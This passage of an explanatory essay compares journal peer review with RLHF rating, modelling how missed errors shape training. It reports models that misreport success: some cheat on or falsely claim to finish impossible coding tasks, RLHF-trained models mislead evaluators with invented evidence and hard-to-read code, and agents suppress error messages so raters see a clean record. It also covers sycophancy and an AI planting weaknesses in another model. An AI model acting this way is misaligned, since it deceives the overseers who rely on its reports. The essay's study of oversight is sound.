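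Some raters also judge work outside their speciality. Google's contractor GlobalLogic had told raters to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, but in December 2024 Android Authority reported that it now told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to review the parts they understood and note what knowledge they lacked, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Google replied that the ratings have no direct impact, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, so a poor rating may have distorted a test of Gemini more than its training.

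A mismatch of this kind probably lowers detection. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials that added a statistical reviewer and found that the final manuscripts improved by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). This evidence is indirect because the trials did not count the errors caught.

Fluent text may make errors even harder for raters to catch. Clumsy sentences and self-contradictory arguments can prompt readers to look more closely, and AI systems now produce few of either. The Scandinavian trial, in which reviewers missed more errors in English, is at best indirect evidence of this. A fair test would compare how often raters catch the same error in polished and unpolished text.

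Published papers also have later readers, like the graduate student who exposed LaCour's study, whereas a preference label usually stays inside the company, so errors that raters miss may last longer. Other checks partly replace these readers. Some projects have a second worker check each task, OpenAI used CriticGPT to re-examine answers that raters had called flawless, and users complain about answers that turn out to be wrong.

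### When the system learns from the verdicts

The largest difference is that when raters pass a flawed answer, training can make the system produce more answers like it, whereas a flawed paper that reviewers pass is simply published.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 50 are obvious and 50 subtle. Raters catch 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and each round of training removes whatever they catch:

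| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 45% |
| After one round | 10 | 45 | 23% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 40.5 | 13% |

After training, the raters are as good as before, and the system makes fewer than half as many errors. But a detection rate measured before training would greatly overstate the share of the remaining errors that raters catch.

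Peer review and training on human ratings both filter out errors that people notice and leave the ones they miss. But training can also create more unnoticed errors. If defending a wrong answer convincingly is an easier way for a system to win approval than solving a hard problem, training will push it towards defending wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models. For reading questions, they rewarded one model using reward models that predicted human judgments. For programming, they rewarded the other for passing the two simplest tests of each program, in imitation of the evaluators' own habits. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They caught these shares of the wrong answers:

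| Task and source of reward | Detection rate before training | Detection rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgments of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading questions, chatbot users' preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

These rates cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions does not explain the change. Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the model's programs after training than before.

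Training had changed the answers themselves. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

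*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that faults in the setup produced much of this effect. For the reading questions, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

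Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with users' preferences as the reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but they still did not see this pattern. The change of model or another adjustment must therefore explain part of the difference, although they attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text.

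They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two conditions. They also do not dispute the general risk, which they say has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward is a poor indicator of whether its answers are true, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when raters can see what they need to judge an answer.

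### Four reasons AI errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that reviewers will find errors harder to spot in AI-written research than in human research. They write about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Paid raters often have easier tasks than these. The paper also relies mainly on examples rather than measurements.

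One of their reasons is selection by optimisation, in which training on human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to catch. Wen's experiment tests this most directly. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that a system may appear to succeed at a task it can't do, but not that people overlook this. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

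They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. An agent testing whether a model behaves deceptively might put "scheming" in the name of the test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer might not think to check file names. The radiologists who overlooked a gorilla while searching for nodules show how easily experts can miss something they do not expect. But an odd mistake can also stand out. Before training, Wen's model sometimes invented evidence that was nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. None of the studies described here compared how well experts catch human and AI errors of equal seriousness, so unfamiliarity could make errors easier or harder to catch.

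A third concern is that future systems may use arguments that people cannot evaluate even with more time, perhaps because the arguments rely on new concepts or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. OpenAI's contest problems do not test this, because they had solutions that people could understand. Raters can refuse to approve arguments they can't follow, but then they would reject some sound work along with some errors they would otherwise have missed. This concern is mostly a forecast, and current raters provide little evidence about it.

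Copies of one model share the same training, so they may make the same mistake many times. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it is 10%. Kim found that AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms far more often than people did, which makes such correlation plausible, although the finding concerned reviews rather than research results. Although correlation does not make any single error harder to see, it makes a shared miss more harmful. It also gives raters more chances to notice an error that some of them can recognise.

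Bowkis and colleagues add that agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. They also doubt that later work will correct the errors in time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and experiments and new theory eventually changed their minds. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, developers could release it before anyone finds the mistake. The argument is much weaker for everyday answers, because a user can discover that a program fails and report it without serious harm.

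### Human authors learn from reviewers too

Peer review can also select for unnoticed errors, because authors can imitate the papers that journals accept. Emerson's reviewers found fewer errors in a paper with a positive result and recommended it more often, so an author who learned from such verdicts would have a reason to present weak results as positive. Authors in Hopewell's study complied with 26 of 28 harmful requests from reviewers, apparently to improve their chances of publication. Selection can favor errors even when no researcher intends to deceive, if careless methods produce publishable results more often than careful ones.

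This reply is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is probably a large one. An author receives a few reviews of each paper, often months after submitting it, and may not know which sentence persuaded the reviewers. In training, a reward model can score far more answers than a person could write, and every score adjusts the system directly. Most authors also care whether their claims are true, and editors generally presume they are honest, while RLHF rewards only what raters prefer. A direct comparison would follow authors over several years and measure whether the errors in their manuscripts become harder for reviewers to find.

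### The differences side by side

| Difference from journal reviewing | Likely effect on detection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter outputs | Raises it if the rater knows the subject | Weak |
| Comparing two answers | Raises it if only one contains the error | Weak |
| Pay | May raise it through greater effort | Very weak |
| Rubrics that require an answer to every item | Raises it, with more false alarms | Moderate, from manuscripts |
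| Tools and running code | Raises it where a test can expose the error | Moderate for code |
| Items with known answers and removal of poor raters | Probably raises it | Weak |
| Several labels per question | Raises it, up to a limit set by shared misses | Strong in radiology, indirect for raters |
| Less time per item | Lowers it | Weak |
| Work outside the rater's speciality | Lowers it | Moderate but indirect |
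| Fluent text | Probably lowers it | Weak |
| No later reader | No direct effect, but missed errors may last longer | Weak |
| Training on raters' verdicts | Lowers it for the errors that remain | Strong argument, disputed experiment |
| Unfamiliar kinds of mistake | Could raise or lower it | Weak |
| Arguments people cannot evaluate | Lowers it | Mostly a forecast |
| Correlated outputs | Little effect on one error, but a shared miss costs more | Indirect |

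## What detection rates imply for training on human feedback

A rater who misses an error can still choose the right answer, perhaps because it is clearer or more complete. The effect of a low detection rate on training therefore also depends on which answer raters prefer when they miss the error.

### What a missed error does to a label

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with one that hides an error. She notices the error with probability *d*, the detection rate, and then picks the correct answer. If she misses it, she prefers the flawed answer with probability *q*. The correct answer wins with probability

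$$d + (1-d)(1-q)$$

In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found 29% of the major errors in the first paper. Raters work under different conditions, so this figure serves only as an illustration here, not as an estimate of how many errors they catch. With *d* = 0.29 and *q* = 0.5, which means that raters who miss the error choose at random, the correct answer wins 64.5% of the time. If *q* is 0.8, it wins only 43% of the time, and a reward model that predicts the labels accurately will favour the flawed answer. This reversal happens once *q* exceeds

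$$\frac{1}{2(1-d)}$$

| Detection rate | Correct answer wins if *q* = 0.5 | Correct answer wins if *q* = 0.8 | Labels reverse if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 28% | 0.56 |
| 29% | 64.5% | 43% | 0.70 |
| 44% | 72% | 55% | 0.89 |
| 60% | 80% | 68% | never |

If raters catch more than half of the errors, their labels cannot favor flawed answers overall, even if they prefer the flawed answer whenever they miss an error. The programmers in Recchia's study caught 98% of the bugs in contest code, but the clinicians caught only 44% of GPT-4's wrong medical answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research in which people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

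The value of *q* probably varies with the kind of error. If wrong answers also tend to be badly written, *q* may be below 0.5, and the labels will be more accurate than the detection rate suggests. But sometimes the correct answer is that the evidence is weak, and raters may prefer a wrong answer that confidently names a single cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for longer answers among the common sources of error in preference data. Raters also tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, which can raise *q* when those answers are wrong.

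The formula assumes that raters never find fault with the correct answer. Suppose instead that they wrongly report an error in it with probability *f*, whether or not they notice the real one, and choose at random if they have found fault with both answers or neither. The correct answer then wins with probability

$$0.5 + \frac{d-f}{2}$$

The usual reviewers in Chauvin's study detected 19% of reporting problems and wrongly flagged 20% of adequate items. Raters with those rates would choose the correct answer 49.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. With COBPeer's rates of 84% and 37%, they would choose it 73.5% of the time.

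An average detection rate can also hide the fact that feedback favours some errors. Suppose *q* is 0.6, and raters notice one half of the errors 58% of the time and never notice the other half. Their average detection rate is still 29%, and the correct answer wins 57% of all comparisons. It wins 75% of comparisons involving errors that raters sometimes notice, but only 40% of those involving errors they never notice. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds will penalise the errors raters sometimes notice and reward the ones they always miss.

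### Random and systematic mistakes

A developer who distrusts individual labels can collect more of them. This table shows how often a majority of independent raters would pick the correct answer if each had a detection rate of 29%:

| Raters | Majority is right if *q* = 0.5 | Majority is right if *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 43% |
| 3 | 71% | 40% |
| 11 | 84% | 32% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 8% |

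When *q* = 0.5, the mistakes are random and extra raters outvote them, but when *q* = 0.8, extra raters make the wrong result more likely. Making the raters in the last column more independent would not help, because they do not copy one another but tend to like the same answer for the same bad reason.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw this distinction in general terms. Random errors around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a lasting shift in one direction remains even if raters are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that prolonged work stress causes such a shift in raters' preferences, but they have not yet tested this hypothesis.

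Suppose all raters notice 29% of errors. When they miss one, rested raters choose between the answers at random, while stressed raters prefer the flawed answer 80% of the time. Most labels would then favor the flawed answer if stressed raters supplied more than about 68% of them.

Training can turn a small majority in the labels into a large change in behaviour. If the correct answer wins 43% of comparisons, an accurate reward model scores the flawed one about 0.27 higher. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by

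$$e^{\text{score difference}/\beta}$$

Suppose the system can give only these two answers and starts by giving the flawed one 20% of the time. With β = 1, that share rises to 25%. With β = 0.1, a weaker penalty, it rises to 79%. If the correct answer instead wins 64.5% of comparisons, its score is about 0.60 higher than the flawed answer's, and with β = 0.1 the flawed answer's share falls below 0.1%. A developer can therefore get good results from raters who miss most errors, as long as they do not favour the flawed answers when they miss the errors.

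Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. When training pushes the system only slightly towards higher rewards, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When training pushes harder, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score higher on average. Such gaps in reward were common in their experiments and changed the system's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

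### Whether checking is easier than producing

The case for human feedback would be much stronger if experts reliably caught errors in work they could not easily have produced. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. He planned for AI systems to produce alignment research and for people to judge it with help from other AI systems.

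In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research. His main evidence, from the 2022 essay, is the NeurIPS experiment. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews together take about 12 hours. Yet two committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

The committees' 77% agreement is good evidence that reviewers learn something about a paper with roughly 1% of the effort of writing it. It is much weaker evidence that their verdicts are reliable, since random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have agreed about 65% of the time. Leike calls the committees' agreement much higher than the 70% to 80% he reports for raters on OpenAI's tasks, but it lies within that range. If those raters were choosing between two answers, they would agree half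 the time by chance, so 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5, compared with 0.34 for the committees.

Leike also reports 94% agreement on papers that committees selected for special presentations, again without a chance baseline. Committees select few papers for these, so if the 94% includes papers that neither committee selected, most of the agreement could be due to chance, as with the NeurIPS ethics flags.

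Even perfect agreement would not show that the committees had caught the papers' errors. *BMJ* reviewers spent only about two hours on a test paper, much less than the research itself must have taken, but they missed about 70% of the major errors. For training, how much easier checking is than producing matters less than whether raters' choices favour correct answers. Cheap checking lets a developer buy more labels, but extra labels reduce only the effect of random mistakes.

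Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution again. This is persuasive about what a research community can eventually recognise, but scientists often become convinced through years of replication and use, which a rater reading a new result does not have. Bowkis and colleagues add that this process works well in physics but less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence.

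Leike names several exceptions. A person can write a signature more easily than someone else can tell whether it is genuine. A malicious AI system might plant a weakness in another model by controlling the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If a reviewer cannot safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he also conceded that people are not very good at evaluating scientific research unless they have a lot of time.

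Another objection is that people who can spot a bad paper may not be able to rank good ones. Citations of NeurIPS papers offer some support for this, since reviewers' scores hardly predicted which accepted papers would be influential.

This difference may matter more as training succeeds. Early on, raters can often compare a clearly bad answer with a decent one. Once most answers look competent, raters have to make the finer distinctions that experts disagree on. But for some purposes, rejecting bad work is enough. If many AI systems explore different research ideas, a mediocre idea that passes the first check may waste only a little computing time before someone tests it.

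### Experiments, proofs and arguments

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how well people can evaluate research depends on what they can check it against. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating work that aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, and work that resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test claims with experiments or mathematics. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall argument that an AI system is safe, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

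What a checker can test may matter more than the subject. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual if nobody can test it before they have to judge it. A reviewer who reads about an experiment but can't repeat it is in much the same position, even in an experimental field. So the *BMJ* results don't necessarily contradict his optimism about ordinary science, although medical trials belong to it. The programmers in Recchia's study, however, could test their verdicts by looking for an input that made the program fail.

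People have a mixed record of catching errors in mathematics. Carlsmith thinks they have done fairly well at judging whether mathematics is correct, and participants in Inglis and Alcock's study did so when the mistakes were clear. But reviewers may not check every step even when they can, and many FrontierMath problems still contained errors after mathematicians had reviewed them.

Conceptual research also lacks agreed answers to score a checker against. Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose judgment an AI system should match. He adds that people judge human research partly by what they know about its author. People may know from a colleague's record that she is trying to get things right, but they may have less such evidence about an AI system and must rely more on the work itself.

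For a study of automated alignment research, Anthropic chose problems such as deception and compliance with harmful requests partly because public benchmarks already measure them. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that his team at Anthropic made little progress on difficult tasks without clear criteria, despite months of work in 2025. He suggests replacing some of the judgments these tasks require with measurable proxies, detailed rubrics or repeated replication. A proxy makes checking more consistent, but someone still has to decide whether a better score means a safer system.

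### Ways to improve the feedback

Narrow questions can raise the detection rate, as COBPeer's did, but only for faults the questions cover. They can also stop an answer's style from affecting how raters judge its accuracy. A developer could ask one rater whether each factual claim is true and another whether the answer is clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends labeling style separately and controlling for length in comparisons. These measures lower *q*, so they can prevent a reversal even if raters notice no more errors than before.

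A developer that knows which trait raters favour too much can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a system more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires a way to recognise agreement, so this approach would not work for a flaw that nobody has identified.

Planted errors could show how often raters miss flaws in AI answers. In his 2023 talk, Leike proposed taking a real AI answer, adding a flaw and randomly showing raters one of the two versions. The detection rate is how often raters catch the added flaw. Their objections to the original answers give a false-alarm rate, if someone checks which objections are right. The developer can then repeat the test while giving raters some form of assistance and measure how much the rates change.

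An audience member pointed out that raters, or an AI assistant, might detect signs of editing instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out. One solution would be to make harmless edits to the originals, so that signs of editing would not reveal which versions had flaws.

A small test can be useful. If raters catch 29 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 38%, well below half. But the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. The test also provides little information about *q*, because the two versions are almost identical apart from the flaw. To measure *q*, the developer would have to use pairs of correct and incorrect answers that differ naturally in length, tone and confidence, then look at which answer raters chose when they missed the error.

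*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that developers often pay raters per example, which gives raters a reason to cut corners. Developers could also use planted errors to set pay, with bonuses for finding them and deductions for false alarms.

Several independent raters help more if they give reasons instead of just voting. Suppose three raters each have a detection rate of 29%, and *q* is 0.8. A majority vote picks the correct answer 40% of the time. If any rater can name a suspected error and a perfectly accurate checker decides whether it is real, the group picks the correct answer about 68% of the time. Real checkers make mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

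This approach depends on a suspected error being easier to confirm than to find. Leike makes the same argument for AI assistants that point out possible bugs. If such an assistant raised detection by half, as model-written criticism did for summaries, a rate of 29% would become 43.5%. If it also caused no false alarms and *q* were 0.8, the correct answer would win 55% of comparisons instead of 43%. But when the assistant finds nothing, the rater has no specific claim to check and still does not know whether the answer is sound.

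Raters also need to see what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses training in which people observe only part of a system's behaviour. This training can lead to deceptive inflation, in which the system makes its performance look better than it is. For example, an AI agent might suppress a program's error messages so that the rater sees a clean record and approves it. The paper also considers correcting for what people could not see, but this requires an accurate model of what was hidden. Showing raters the full record is simpler where possible.

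For some tasks, a developer can replace the rater's verdict with a mechanical check. Leike gives the example of AI-written mathematical proofs, which a proof checker can verify step by step. A persuasive explanation does not help an invalid proof pass, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Code tests have similar limits, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified showed. A faulty test gives the same wrong result every time, so rerunning it does not help.

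Many of the tasks developers hire experts for have no such check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that careful selection of judges, better training and structured review will be enough for the hardest of them. Dividing a task into smaller questions may help, but some of those questions will still require judgment, and the answers may share the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Researchers could then measure how much each method helps the non-experts, using the experts' answers as the reference standard.
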